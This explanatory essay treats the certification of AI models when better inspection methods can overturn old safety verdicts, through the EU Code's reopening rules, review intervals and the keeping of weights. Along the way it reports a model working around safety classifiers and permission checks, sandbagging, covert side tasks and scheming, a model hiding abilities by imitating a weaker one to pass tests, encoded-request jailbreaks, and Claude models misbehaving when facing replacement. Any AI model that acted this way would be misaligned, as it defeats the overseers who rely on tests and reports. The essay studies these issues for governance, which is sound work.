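# Certifying AI models when inspection methods will improve

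## What a safety verdict on a model rests on

A safety verdict on an AI model is a decision that the model is acceptable, or that it lacks some harmful property. Developers reach such verdicts before they release a model, regulators while they supervise it, and courts when somebody sues. Each verdict depends on the inspection methods available at the time, and these methods are young and improving. A later method may therefore show that a model, unchanged for years, never had the properties its approval assumed. Neither law nor industry practice has settled what should happen then.

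### Models and the ways of inspecting them

The models at issue are large neural networks, which consist of layers of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. The weights are the numbers that record those strengths. Training adjusts the weights repeatedly until the model's output is useful. For most purposes the finished weights are the model, so anyone who copies them has copied the model. While the trained model processes an input, its weights stay fixed and its units take temporary values, called activations, that differ with every prompt.

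Nobody writes a model's weights by hand or can tell what they do just by reading them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026), an assessment by more than 100 experts, describes the inner workings of models as poorly understood. Most inspection is therefore behavioural, meaning that testers give the model inputs and judge its outputs. They may use a benchmark, which is a fixed set of scored tasks, or red-teaming, in which they act as attackers and search for inputs that produce harmful output. Interpretability instead tries to explain behaviour from the weights and activations. One common tool is the probe, a small detector that researchers fit to a model's activations to see whether they contain a given piece of information.

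Elicitation means bringing out everything a model can do, so that tests do not understate its abilities. One developer's framework, quoted in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), lists "prompt engineering, fine-tuning, and agentic tool usage", which means careful wording, some extra training, and letting the model use software tools. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers report AI capabilities, cites work by the testing organisation METR in which differences in elicitation affected results on certain multi-step tasks much more than differences between model versions did.

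Extraction means recovering training data from a finished model. For example, a researcher might type in the opening lines of a novel and check whether the model continues with the novel's actual text. The same approach can recover personal data.

### Four verdicts and their evidence

The most familiar verdict is that a model lacks a dangerous capability. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, gives a typical example. Anthropic judged that the underlying model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts needed to make a novel one. The company based this judgment on manual and automated tests and held it "with some uncertainty".

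Another verdict is that the model is not secretly pursuing a goal its developer never intended. To reach it, testers examine the model's behavior in many staged situations, logs of real use, and, increasingly, internal activations. Anthropic reported that its monitoring of one model found no long-horizon strategic deception and no sandbagging (deliberate underperformance on tests). In fewer than 0.01% of monitored completions, the model worked around safety classifiers or broken permission checks, apparently to finish the user's task. Anthropic also found this model among the most capable it had tested at controlling its written reasoning and at completing covert side tasks undetected, and took that as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. The same abilities could have helped the model pass falsely if it did have a hidden goal.

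Courts and data-protection authorities deal with a third kind of verdict, that a model does not contain certain data, such as a copyrighted book or a person's details. Training records can show that the developer used the book, but a model may retain little of a text it was trained on. The other evidence comes from trying to extract the data with prompts, and a failed attempt shows only that those prompts did not work.

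The remaining verdict is that a model's safeguards work. Safeguards are the refusal training, filters and monitors that stop a capable model from helping with harmful requests. They can differ between products built on the same weights. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, for example, have identical weights, but Mythos has looser safeguards for vetted users. A verdict on safeguards therefore applies to a product as its developer runs it, whereas the other verdicts apply mainly to the weights.

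Claims about capability, hidden aims and stored data all assert that something is absent, so a single counterexample can overturn them. Even a thousand failed attempts to demonstrate a capability don't rule out that the next will succeed. The claim that safeguards hold is at least partly positive, since testers can measure the share of attacks that a filter stops. But attackers need only one route through, so developers also report an absence here. Anthropic, for example, wrote that it had found no evidence of a critical jailbreak, meaning a severe way round the safeguards, for Fable 5.1. Later discoveries can overturn such findings. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) mentions a system that gave out dangerous instructions whenever the request came in an unusual encoding, a flaw that researchers discovered only after release. Bengio and colleagues warn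 more generally that a red team's failure to find risks does not mean the risks are low, particularly when the team had limited access or resources.

The usual explanation for the fragility of a safety verdict is that the testers did not try hard enough. *Restricting the Model, Missing the System* (2026), a paper on the governance of offensive AI, describes a developer's capability result as a lower bound, which an outsider with more computing power or better tools can exceed. It recommends that developers publish results as lower bounds and state how they elicited them.

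*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) describes a further limit, which comes from the tester. Any tester, human or machine, sorts what it sees into classes whose members it cannot tell apart. Suppose a model draws every distinction the tester draws, and some finer ones. Given information about the tester's classes, the model can ignore its finer distinctions and answer as a model without them would, so its replies do not reveal them. A model that lacks one of the tester's distinctions cannot answer as if it had it. It must treat the two inputs alike, and a tester who can tell them apart will detect the failure by trying both. Passing a test therefore shows that a model can distinguish at least what the test requires, but does not show how much more it can distinguish.

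No behavioural test can distinguish a model that exactly imitates a weaker one from the weaker model itself, and a probe that gives the same reading for two internal states cannot show which one the model is in. Better instruments can help against cruder concealment, but testers get no warning that they need them, because a pass looks the same whether or not the test was adequate. Mahran concludes that a safety case (a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use) must rest on the assumption that the model is cooperating if behaviour is the only evidence that the model lacks an ability.

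This result concerns what a model could hide. The proof assumes the model can use any rule for turning what it perceives into replies, and does not establish whether a real network could compute the right one. The result also concerns the ability to tell inputs apart, which is necessary but not sufficient for success at a task. For a model with no motive or skill for concealment, a long and well-funded failure to elicit a capability is still decent evidence, though not proof, that the capability is missing. The strength of that evidence depends on the tools available at the time.

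Statistics can bound a failure rate, under narrower conditions. *Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes that a public authority first set an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of ordinary disturbances to the input, ε. Testers then sample disturbed inputs and calculate an upper limit on the failure rate, and the system passes only if that limit does not exceed δ. The paper's example is an automatic braking system held to aviation's figure of one failure in a billion hours. If a system fails independently in one trial out of a billion, testers need about 4.6 billion trials before the chance of seeing no failures drops below 1%. The method also covers only random disturbances, not deliberate attacks, and its statistical assumptions often fail for language models when the disturbance is a simple typing error. It therefore suits brakes better than the verdicts described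 above, where the worry is a rare input that someone chooses deliberately or a model that behaves differently under test.

### How a verdict falls

In January, the developer of a hypothetical model called Linnet tests whether the model can break into a company's network unaided, finds that it cannot, and releases it on that basis.

In March the developer trains Linnet further on programming tasks and sells the new version in place of the old one. January's verdict lapses because the new version has different weights.

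Or suppose the weights stay the same, but in June a regulator decides that helping a skilled human intruder is also unacceptable. January's tests had already shown that Linnet could do that much, and no rule forbade it at the time. The developer's findings remain true after the rule changes.

Now suppose that neither Linnet nor the rule changes. In September a research group finds a better way for models to keep notes and retry failed steps, and with this method Linnet gets through the network using the same weights it had in January. The verdict was wrong when the developer gave it, but nobody knew until September. Everything that follows is about this last case, in which the model stays the same but what people know about it changes.

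New knowledge about a model differs from retraining or a new rule in ways that matter for policy. A developer knows when it has retrained a model, and a legislature can give notice of a new rule, but new knowledge can arrive at any time, often from outsiders. It also applies to the model as it has been since release, so it bears on any harm that has occurred since then. A new inspection method may work on many models at once. New knowledge can also favour the developer. In 2025, as Bengio and colleagues report, several developers added safeguards because they could not rule out that their models would help novices make weapons. Better tests might show that some of those safeguards were unnecessary.

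It is not always clear whether a model has changed or only our knowledge of it has. Somebody could object that September's Linnet, with its notes and retries, is a new system, so the model did change. Mahran treats this as a choice about what the verdict covers. If it covered only the weights, the added software is another kind of input, and the discovery is new knowledge about an old model. If it covered the whole product, different software makes a different product. Failing to specify which one a verdict covers leaves room for this dispute later.

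In its September card, Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as low, up from very low. It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after disclosures about how models had behaved in cybersecurity tests. New knowledge changed the rating, but the case is not clear-cut because the card also covered a new model.

Certification proposals tend to account for changes to a model but overlook new discoveries about a model that hasn't changed. Levy and Perl require a new certificate when a developer materially updates a system or when its field of use changes. Under their scheme, a repeat test can invalidate the old certificate, but nobody has to run one when someone discovers something new about an unchanged system.

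### Who issues verdicts in late 2026

Developers issue most safety verdicts on AI models, and they issue them about their own products. Twelve companies published or updated safety frameworks in 2025, according to Bengio and colleagues, who found no established mechanism for validating a developer's decision to accept a risk before release. These frameworks set thresholds of capability or risk and state what the company will do if a model crosses one. Outside testers contribute, but Anthropic, for example, ran the majority of its evaluations in-house.

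In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most advanced general-purpose models to assess and reduce large-scale risks, and a voluntary Code of Practice sets out how. According to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University, a provider that signs the Code chooses its own acceptable level of risk, but must fix it in advance and justify each release against it in a model report. Signatories also commit to assessing risk after release, with rules on when to reopen an earlier conclusion. The EU's AI Office supervises all this and has had enforcement powers since 2 August 2026. According to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations for providers* (2026), the Office may demand information, seek access to a model to evaluate it, require measures against a risk, impose fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover, and have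 a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model. It prefers to begin with technical talks. The Office can find a provider in breach, but it does not certify models as safe. Limited resources may also restrict its supervision. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report that judged the Office's projected staff and budget inadequate.

American officials get early access to some models through voluntary agreements with developers. The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), an executive order of 2 June, told agencies to build a classified benchmark of cyber ability. The director of the National Security Agency uses it to decide whether a model counts as a "covered frontier model". Developers may then give the government access to the model for up to 30 days before they release it to other trusted partners.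 The designation identifies a model as powerful but does not clear it as safe, and under section 3(c) the scheme cannot be read as authorising compulsory licensing. Separately, the Commerce Department's AI testing centre, CAISI, has voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for national-security risks before release, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026).

Sources disagree about how voluntary this is in practice. An analysis in Just Security argues that the administration could not lawfully have imposed a permit system without a statute authorising it. *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress, 2026) argues that such a system exists in practice, under a framework that officials reportedly finalised in August and have not published. The government had already forced a released Anthropic model off the market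 in June. Transformer complained in *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* that this decision rested on no formal testing process.

Courts decide case by case. A judge may have to determine, on the evidence the parties bring, whether a particular model contains a copy of a particular work, but the ruling does not certify the model for anything else. China requires security assessments of generative services that can sway public opinion, but Levy and Perl describe its risk classification as based mainly on influence over political discourse. No government issues a general certificate for frontier models. When people call a model "approved", they usually mean that its developer decided to release it and that no authority has objected.

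### Five positions

People disagree about what should happen when new knowledge undermines one of these verdicts. Some want approvals to expire after a set time, and to be reopened sooner if a specified event occurs, such as the arrival of a new test method. Others give priority to preservation and would require developers to keep the weights of retired models, along with whatever is needed to run them, so that later inspectors can examine them. Advocates of liability would leave the original approval in place and make developers pay if the model turns out to have caused harm. Defenders of finality hold that an approval should stand unless the model or the rule changes, because developers and their customers have to be able to rely on it. Some distrust inspection so much that they would base approval on other grounds, such as limits on where a model may run and what it may access.

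Whether a safety verdict should be final depends partly on how often better tools overturn such verdicts. If they seldom do, final approvals do little harm, but if they often do, an approval based on today's inspection is less reliable than it appears. It also matters whether a court's finding about what a model contains can still stand after a later extraction, and whether fields that have reopened old decisions, from criminal convictions to drug approvals, corrected enough errors to justify the disruption. What a corrected verdict can achieve depends on how the model was released. A developer can switch off a model that runs only on its own servers, but Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall an open-weight model, one whose weights anyone can download, once it is out.

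## The case for approvals that expire and can be reopened

Supporters of revisable certification want whoever approves a model to record what the approval depends on and what date or event will end it. The approver of Linnet, the hypothetical model described above, might write that Linnet is acceptable because it cannot break into a company's network unaided, and that testers established this in January with a particular set of software tools. The approval might last for a year or until somebody publishes a markedly better way of running such models. September's discovery would then end the approval without anyone having to show that the developer had been careless.

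Older branches of engineering have less need for approvals that expire and can be reopened. In *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026) explain that engineers in aerospace, rail and nuclear power usually build to a precise specification, work out how the design could fail, and then leave the safety case largely alone until the design changes or the next certification cycle begins. AI developers learn what a model can do only after training it, and they keep learning more after releasing it. Lee and colleagues therefore argue that developers should update an AI safety case continually.

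Dynamic certification is a similar proposal for drones, delivery robots and other machines that learn. A regulator would approve particular pairs of a use and a setting, such as parcel delivery by drone in an industrial park with little public traffic, and widen or narrow the list as evidence comes in. Testing would begin while the design is still easy to change and continue under supervision after release. The scheme fits a general-purpose model less well than a drone, because the model's users choose the settings.

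The most detailed request comes from *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026), which reviews a safety case that Google DeepMind published in 2025 for its model Gemini 2.5 Pro. DeepMind argued that the model could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. It reasoned that a model would have to hide its actions as well as the most skilled humans can, and also understand its own situation. DeepMind's tests indicated that Gemini 2.5 Pro fell short.

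DeepMind expected this conclusion to hold for the model's immediate successors within four months. The reviewers objected that no measurable criterion supported that period, and that the company would meanwhile be working to improve its models' ability to plan and to model other minds. Those abilities make a product more useful but also make deception easier. The reviewers asked developers to set triggers for re-evaluation, such as a model update, a jump in capability, a wider deployment or new information about threats. They also asked for validity boundaries, which are stated limits on version, setting and capability beyond which the safety case no longer holds. They warned that even a well-built case "degrades silently" without these.

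Most of those triggers concern a change in the model or its use. The reviewers come closer to the problem of an unchanged model when they say that the tests themselves have a "finite shelf life". A model that becomes stealthy enough will pass the tests meant to detect stealth, and DeepMind gave no reason to think that this had not already happened. The reviewers also found a weakness without using a new test. DeepMind had assumed that a harmful act would need exceptional stealth to get past ordinary oversight. The reviewers countered with the CrowdStrike outage of July 2024, in which a faulty software update crashed 8.5 million Windows systems although nobody had concealed anything. A list of triggers limited to new test methods would not cover a discovery like that. The reviewers could not tell, however, whether DeepMind had used the safety case to decide on release or had published it only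 as research.

### The EU Code, measure by measure

The fullest set of reopening rules now in use is in the Safety and Security chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Independent experts drafted it, with Matthias Samwald, Yoshua Bengio and Marietje Schaake chairing the working groups, and the Commission published it in July 2025. Its legal weight is modest. The Code states that adherence is not conclusive evidence of compliance with the AI Act. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amending law known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, also states that such codes grant no "presumption of conformity", which would have meant that regulators assumed signatories were complying with the Act. CSET had expected companies that signed to gain this presumption.

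Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a developer, before release, to define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, decide which tiers are acceptable, and add a safety margin. Suppose that Linnet's developer sets its limit at breaking into a company network unaided, a task with ten stages, and that Linnet completes seven of them in January. The developer has to ask how many more stages Linnet might complete with better elicitation. The chapter requires the margin to account for uncertainties that include under-elicitation and the historical accuracy of similar assessments. If better tools have often overturned verdicts of this kind, the margin should be wide. The chapter doesn't specify a width and requires only that the margin be appropriate to the risk. A margin of two stages would protect the verdict against a new method that adds one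 stage, but not against a method that adds three.

Measure 7.2 requires the Model Report, in which the developer justifies the release to the AI Office, to also state the reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. Linnet's developer could write that its justification fails if any published method takes the model past the eighth stage. A vague condition, such as "significant advances in elicitation", would satisfy the measure's wording almost as well but be much harder to enforce.

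After release, Measure 7.6 obliges the developer to update the report once it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined the justification. The chapter gives five examples of such grounds. Four are that a condition the developer named in advance has been met, that the model's abilities have changed materially, that its use has changed materially, and that the model or a similar one has been involved in a serious incident or near miss. The fifth, which fits September's Linnet, can apply even if the model has not changed. It covers developments that "materially improve the state of the art of model evaluation methods" or otherwise suggest that the original assessment was materially inaccurate.

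To update the report, the developer must repeat the full risk assessment, except for the parts that are still sound, and record what it changed and why. If it now finds the risk unacceptable, it has committed to adding safeguards or to restricting, withdrawing or recalling the model as necessary. It sends the new report to the AI Office within five business days of approving it internally.

The deadlines are stricter for changes to a model than for discoveries about it. A developer that alters a model must finish the new assessment before releasing the altered version. A developer that learns something new about an unaltered model has "a reasonable amount of time" after becoming aware of it, and the chapter does not require the developer to suspend the model in the meantime. Suspension would disrupt customers who already depend on the model, but without it a model can stay in use for months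 after its justification has failed.

The chapter also requires a developer to send the AI Office an updated report on its most capable models on the market at least every six months. The developer may skip this if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" compared with one already assessed. It may also skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities (its behavioural tendencies) and affordances (such as the tools it can use) have not changed since the last report. That last exception exempts an unchanged Linnet from the six-month updates. For any unchanged model, an update prompted by a new discovery therefore depends almost entirely on the fifth example in Measure 7.6.

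Every 12 months, a signatory must assess whether its general safety framework still suits the risks of its models. This is a partial safeguard, because it could prompt the signatory to re-examine an old model. The developer's duty to monitor a model ends when it retires the model from the market, though it must keep some documents for ten years after release.

### When one verdict supports others

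Under the "similarly safe or safer" rule in Appendix 2, developers don't have to assess every minor model from scratch. A developer first picks a safe reference model, which must either have passed the full assessment or have reached the market before the chapter was published. The developer must know the reference model well and have no other reasonable grounds to think its risks are unacceptable.

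To qualify by comparison with the first model, a second model must raise no materially different risk scenario, score at most negligibly higher on lightweight benchmarks, and have no known feature that would materially increase the risk. If it qualifies, the developer may skip independent external evaluation of the second model, the six-month updates, and the publication of a summary report.

Suppose Linnet is the reference for two cheaper models, Siskin and Redpoll. Once Linnet gets through the network using September's method, it can no longer serve as a safe reference for cyber risk, and the case for the other two models loses its support. Their developer must find another safe reference within six months or carry out the assessment it skipped. Siskin and Redpoll may still be harmless. They scored below Linnet in January, but that ranking may not hold, because a method that improves note-keeping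 and retries might help a small model more than a large one. The same discovery could show both that Linnet was never a safe reference and that its comparison with the others was unreliable.

The replacement could have the same defect. If the developer picks another model that it cleared in January with January's methods, it repeats the original mistake, unless it accepts that September's method gives reasonable grounds for doubt about that model too. Models that reached the market before July 2025 are a particular weakness, since they can serve as references without having passed the chapter's full assessment. The six-month allowance makes sense when a reference fails for reasons peculiar to it, but it is harder to defend when a new method casts doubt on every model the developer has tested in the same way.

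The developer has to justify the comparison in its Model Report, so the AI Office can trace which models depend on which. Outsiders may not know, because the chapter does not require a public summary for a model that qualifies under this rule.

### Certificates with an end date

The Code never makes a model's approval lapse merely because time has passed. The EU AI Act does so for some high-risk systems, a category that covers AI in certain regulated products and in sensitive uses such as biometric identification. Under Article 44, a certificate lasts for the period stated on it, up to five years for AI covered by existing product-safety law (Annex I) and up to four for the Act's own list of sensitive uses (Annex III). The issuing body can extend it, each time by up to the same maximum, but only after reassessing the system. EU rules on pesticides and on the security of digital products also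 rely on renewal.

The certifying body must also suspend, withdraw or restrict a certificate before it expires if it finds that the system "no longer meets" the requirements, unless the provider corrects the problem by a deadline. Read literally, "no longer meets" describes a system that once met the requirements and then stopped. The phrase fits less well for a system that never met them but passed because the tests were weak, although it would be odd if the certifying body had to leave that system's certificate in force.

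These provisions will have little effect for some time. The Digital Omnibus postponed the requirements that systems are certified against, from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for Annex I systems. A four-year certificate issued on 2 December 2027 would run until December 2031. Among Annex III systems, only biometric ones currently need an outside assessor. A high-risk system that reaches the market before the relevant date may stay on sale without further certification as long as its design does not change, regardless of later test results. None of these certificates covers a general-purpose model as such.

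One reopening rule in the Omnibus might apply when new knowledge emerges. It covers AI Office investigations of systems that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The company can end the investigation by offering binding commitments, but under Article 75b the Office may reopen the case if the facts change materially, if the company breaks its commitments, or if the decision rested on "incomplete, incorrect or misleading information" from the company. If Linnet's developer had told the Office in good faith that Linnet could not break into a network, September's result would show that this information was incorrect, and the article makes no exception for honest mistakes.

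### How long an approval should last

Terms of five years, four years and six months can't all be right for the same risk. *AI Impermanence* (Brecker, Lins and colleagues, 2025) argues against any standard period. It draws on 2022 interviews with 26 practitioners and researchers about how AI systems change after assessment, and concludes that a fixed term such as three years gives false comfort because a system's inputs can change even when the system itself does not. In March 2020, for instance, the accuracy of one model at the grocery service Instacart fell from 93% to 61% because customers had suddenly begun to shop differently. The paper does not discuss new test methods, but its recommendation applies to them too, since the right period depends on how quickly the grounds for a verdict change. The paper also stresses that reassessment is expensive, partly because assessors often have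 to examine the whole system again after a change to one part.

A simple calculation shows how these considerations trade off. It is an illustration, and all the figures in it are invented. Let c be the cost of one review and T the number of years between reviews, so that reviews cost c/T a year. Let λ be the number of times a year that somebody produces a tool able to overturn the verdict, and h the yearly cost of leaving a wrong verdict uncorrected. A new tool is equally likely to appear at any point between two reviews, so the error lasts for T/2 years on average before the next review finds it. The expected yearly cost is then

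c/T + λhT/2.

Longer intervals reduce the first term and increase the second. The total is lowest where the two are equal, at

T = √(2c/λh).

Suppose a review costs $2 million, a tool that overturns the verdict arrives once every five years on average (λ = 0.2), and a wrong verdict costs $50 million a year. The best interval between reviews is then √0.4 ≈ 0.63 years, or about 7.6 months.

| Time between reviews | Yearly cost of reviews ($m) | Yearly cost of errors ($m) | Total ($m) |
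|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8.00 | 1.25 | 9.25 |
| 6 months | 4.00 | 2.50 | 6.50 |
| 7.6 months | 3.16 | 3.16 | 6.32 |
| 12 months | 2.00 | 5.00 | 7.00 |
| 2 years | 1.00 | 10.00 | 11.00 |
| 4 years | 0.50 | 20.00 | 20.50 |

The formula overstates the cost of long intervals because it counts a second tool that would overturn the verdict even when the first has already made the verdict wrong. Correcting for this brings the four-year total down to about $16 million, still well over twice the minimum. The curve is fairly flat around the minimum, so reviewing every six months or every year costs little more than reviewing at the best interval. The square root also reduces the effect of errors in the inputs, so a regulator that underestimates λ by a factor of four will choose an interval only twice as long as it should be. The best interval rises to two years for a less dangerous model with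 an h of $5 million.

Reviews on a fixed schedule waste money when no new inspection method has appeared, and they can come late after one does. The developer could instead watch for new methods, at a cost of $0.5 million a year, and complete a review about five weeks after one appears. With the same figures as before, this approach costs about $1.9 million a year, less than a third of the cost of the best fixed schedule. It would remain cheaper even if false alarms caused two unnecessary reviews every year.

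That advantage depends on someone noticing when a new tool would overturn an approval. If the developer misses one such tool in four, and each resulting error lasts two years, relying on the trigger alone costs about $6.6 million a year, slightly more than relying on scheduled reviews. The cheapest arrangement is then to use the trigger for the tools the developer notices and a routine review every 15 months to catch the rest, for about $4.7 million in total. On these assumptions, the EU Code is right to include both a trigger and a routine review, but its exception for unchanged models removes the routine review where a missed trigger would do the most harm.

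The calculation also assumes that a review ends the harm. That assumption is reasonable for a model on its developer's servers, but much less so for one that anybody can download.

### Who decides that a trigger has occurred

Critics can object that reopening rules rely on developers to trigger them. Under the Code, the developer initially judges whether it has "reasonable grounds", whether a new method is a material improvement, and how long an update should reasonably take. The period for updating starts only when the developer becomes aware of the problem. A company that suspects a new method would overturn its verdict has a motive to call the improvement minor or to delay trying it. It also has less reason to invent better tests, since each one could reopen its own approvals. Barrett and colleagues, who worked from a developer's safety case for its own model, cite confirmation bias and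 conflicting incentives as reasons for outside review.

The public also can't easily check how often the trigger for new methods has led to an update, because Model Reports go to the AI Office and companies have to publish summaries only when that is necessary to assess or reduce the risk. Anthropic's higher misalignment rating in September shows that a developer will sometimes revise a judgement against its own interest. But the company published that revision in the system card for a new model, which it had to write anyway.

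The Code does give outsiders some ways to press a developer to update its Model Report. Developers must offer independent evaluators free access to their most capable versions and the versions with the fewest safeguards, again with an exception for "similarly safe or safer" models. They may not retaliate against evaluators who follow the rules, and they normally cannot delay publication of a finding by more than 30 business days. Once an evaluator has told a developer that Linnet can break into networks, the developer can hardly deny knowing, and the AI Office can then ask why the Model Report has not changed.

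It is less certain whether the Office will ask. In a statement accompanying the Code, its chairs and vice-chairs worried that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI. They called for a technical foresight unit and for 100 staff in the safety unit. The Digital Omnibus has since promised the Office "adequate resources", subject to the normal budget procedure, but gives no figure.

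It would be better if the AI Office, rather than the developer, made the first decision. The Office could announce that a particular method counts as a material improvement, which would start the time limit for every signatory on the same day. This would modestly extend the drafters' existing recommendation that the Office issue continuing guidance on how to comply in light of new developments. The work looks manageable. The drafters assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would fall under these rules, and the DeepMind review took six people about four person-months in total. One review of that size for each of 15 companies would take 60 person-months, or five people working for a year. However, the DeepMind reviewers worked from published documents, and running a new method on the models themselves would take more time and far more access.

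## The case for keeping the weights so models can be inspected again

A reviewer can run a new inspection method on an old model only if somebody still has the model. Suppose a model called Linnet is tested in January, and its developer replaces it in June and deletes the weights. If a research group publishes a better inspection method in September, nobody can use it to find out whether Linnet would have passed. The January test reports survive, but they contain only Linnet's answers to those tests. Supporters of weight retention want to prevent this loss. Anti-doping authorities store athletes' samples for much the same reason, so that they can retest them when methods improve.

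Records are enough for some purposes, such as rereading old transcripts with a better way of spotting deception. But interpretability tools mostly work on activations, which exist only while the model is running. Researchers have to fit a probe to each model separately, because each training run arranges a model's internal signals differently. They also need the model to train sparse autoencoders, which break activations into simpler recurring patterns, and natural language autoencoders, which turn activations into readable text. Elicitation often requires the weights too, since one way to bring out a hidden ability is to train the model a little further.

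A model may still need to be inspected after people stop using it. Someone whom Linnet harmed in April may not sue until two years later, and Siskin and Redpoll may still be on sale on the strength of their comparison with Linnet. Old models also offer the most direct way to measure how reliable safety tests are. The safety margins in the EU Code are meant to reflect that reliability, but establishing it requires retesting models that passed in earlier years with later tools. Vale argues in an essay that the loss of models that ran only on their makers' servers harms both research and accountability. A reader added that many theories of misalignment predict differences between models, so researchers need several generations of models to test those theories.

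### What companies have promised

The clearest public promise is Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (November 2025). Anthropic promised to keep the weights of every model it has publicly released, and of every model it puts to significant internal use from then on, for at least as long as the company exists. It called this a "small and low-cost first step".

Anthropic gave four reasons for keeping model weights. Some Claude models had misbehaved in tests when they faced replacement and had no other recourse. Some users value a particular model even when a newer one is more capable. Researchers can still learn from past models, especially by comparing them with modern ones. Most speculatively, models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences. The research reason is closest to the case for inspecting models again, but Anthropic did not mention checking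 old safety verdicts.

Two of these reasons, avoiding provoking a model and protecting its welfare, are open to dispute. Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematical statistician, argues in *On model weight preservation* (2025) that a developer who must adopt a policy to avoid provoking a model should not have deployed that model. The problem may also be shrinking. Starlight (2026) reports in *Model deprecations are corrosive to alignment* that newer Claude models are significantly less averse to retirement than older ones, though she suspects an unhealthy adaptation. *Model weight preservation*, an essay on the moral status of AI systems, compares stored weights to stored DNA and expresses doubt that keeping one copy would help any being associated with the model to survive. The case for keeping weights for audit does not depend on either reason. The programmer Simon Willison, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's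 *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation* (2025), dismissed the talk of model welfare as science fiction but fully supported archiving weights.

A company's reason for keeping weights affects how useful its promise is to an inspector. A company that keeps them for the sake of the model or its users doesn't need to let outsiders examine them, and Anthropic's promise doesn't give outsiders the right to do so. *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which describes the character Anthropic wants its models to have, restates the promise with an exception for "extreme cases", such as a legal duty to delete the weights. It also says that Anthropic will try to preserve the weights even after the company ceases to exist.

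Claude Opus 3 was the first model to go through Anthropic's full retirement process, on 5 January 2026. According to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*, paying users of its chat service can still talk to the model, and developers can request access through its programming interface. Outsiders can therefore try new behavioural tests on Opus 3, but they can't read its activations. Anthropic did not promise the same access to later models, because the cost of serving models rises roughly with their number. Tom's Guide reported in *OpenAI killed my favorite AI model* that Anthropic was due to retire Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in mid-June.

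Mowshowitz wrote in November 2025 that Anthropic's promise went beyond anything he had seen at other AI companies. OpenAI's *Deprecations* says customers normally get at least six months' notice before a generally available model retires, which helps them switch but does not preserve the model's weights. TechRadar's *Goodbye, ChatGPT-4* reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company would keep GPT-4's weights "on a special hard drive" for historians, but his remark concerned only that model.

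OpenAI removed a later model, GPT-4o, from ChatGPT in February 2026, and some of the model's users have campaigned to save it since. The Chinese technology outlet 量子位 reports in *下架8个月，GPT-4o的拯救行动居然还在继续* (2026) that a coalition led by an Austrian digital-rights group asked OpenAI in July to release the weights, or at least to promise publicly not to delete them. OpenAI had not replied by October.

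The coalition argued that OpenAI should release the weights because its August 2024 system card had rated GPT-4o a low risk for cybersecurity, biological threats and autonomy. This argument treats the ratings as final, though they are two years old and predate the March 2025 version the coalition wants. If OpenAI keeps the weights unpublished, inspectors can check the ratings with the tools of 2026 or 2030 before any release, since the model can't be withdrawn after its weights are published.

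Google planned to retire Gemini 2.5 Pro, the model in DeepMind's safety case on scheming, on 17 June 2026. In *Proposal*, a post on Google's developer forum, an independent developer asked the company to preserve the weights by depositing them with a third party or releasing them under a research licence. Google does not appear to have publicly promised to keep them. If it deletes them, nobody will be able to use better tools to check whether the model was as poor at stealth as DeepMind's tests indicated. Open-weight models largely avoid this problem, because anyone who has downloaded one can keep it.

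### What an inspector needs besides the weights

The weights are useless to an inspector who cannot run them, and they may mislead one who runs them differently from the original product.

| What to keep | What it is | Why a later inspector needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Tokenizer | The program that cuts text into the numbered pieces a model reads | With the wrong one, the model receives gibberish |
| Architecture and inference code | The plan of the network and the software that runs it | Small differences in the arithmetic can change an answer |
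| System prompts | Standing instructions that come before the user's message | The same weights can behave differently under other instructions |
| Safety filters | Separate programs, often models themselves, that block requests or replies | A verdict on safeguards depends on them |
| Intermediate checkpoints | Copies of the weights from earlier stages of training | They can show when an ability or aim first appeared |
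| Training data records | A list of what the developer trained the model on, and ideally the data | They help to tell a memorised passage from a lucky guess |
| Logs | Records of tests and of real use | They show whether anyone actually used an ability that testers missed |

How much of this a developer has to keep depends on the verdict. If January's verdict on Linnet covered only the weights, an inspector could manage with the items in the first two rows and a record of the tests. If it covered the whole product, the inspector would also need the prompts and filters as they stood in January, and developers change those often. The checkpoints matter more when the question is about hidden aims, and the training records matter more in a copyright dispute.

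The developer must also identify the right version. The name GPT-4o, for example, covered several models. 量子位 reports that OpenAI withdrew an April 2025 update within days because it flattered users excessively, and that the company planned to stop serving the earliest version, from May 2024, on 23 October 2026. A promise to keep "GPT-4o" could leave out the version a plaintiff had used.

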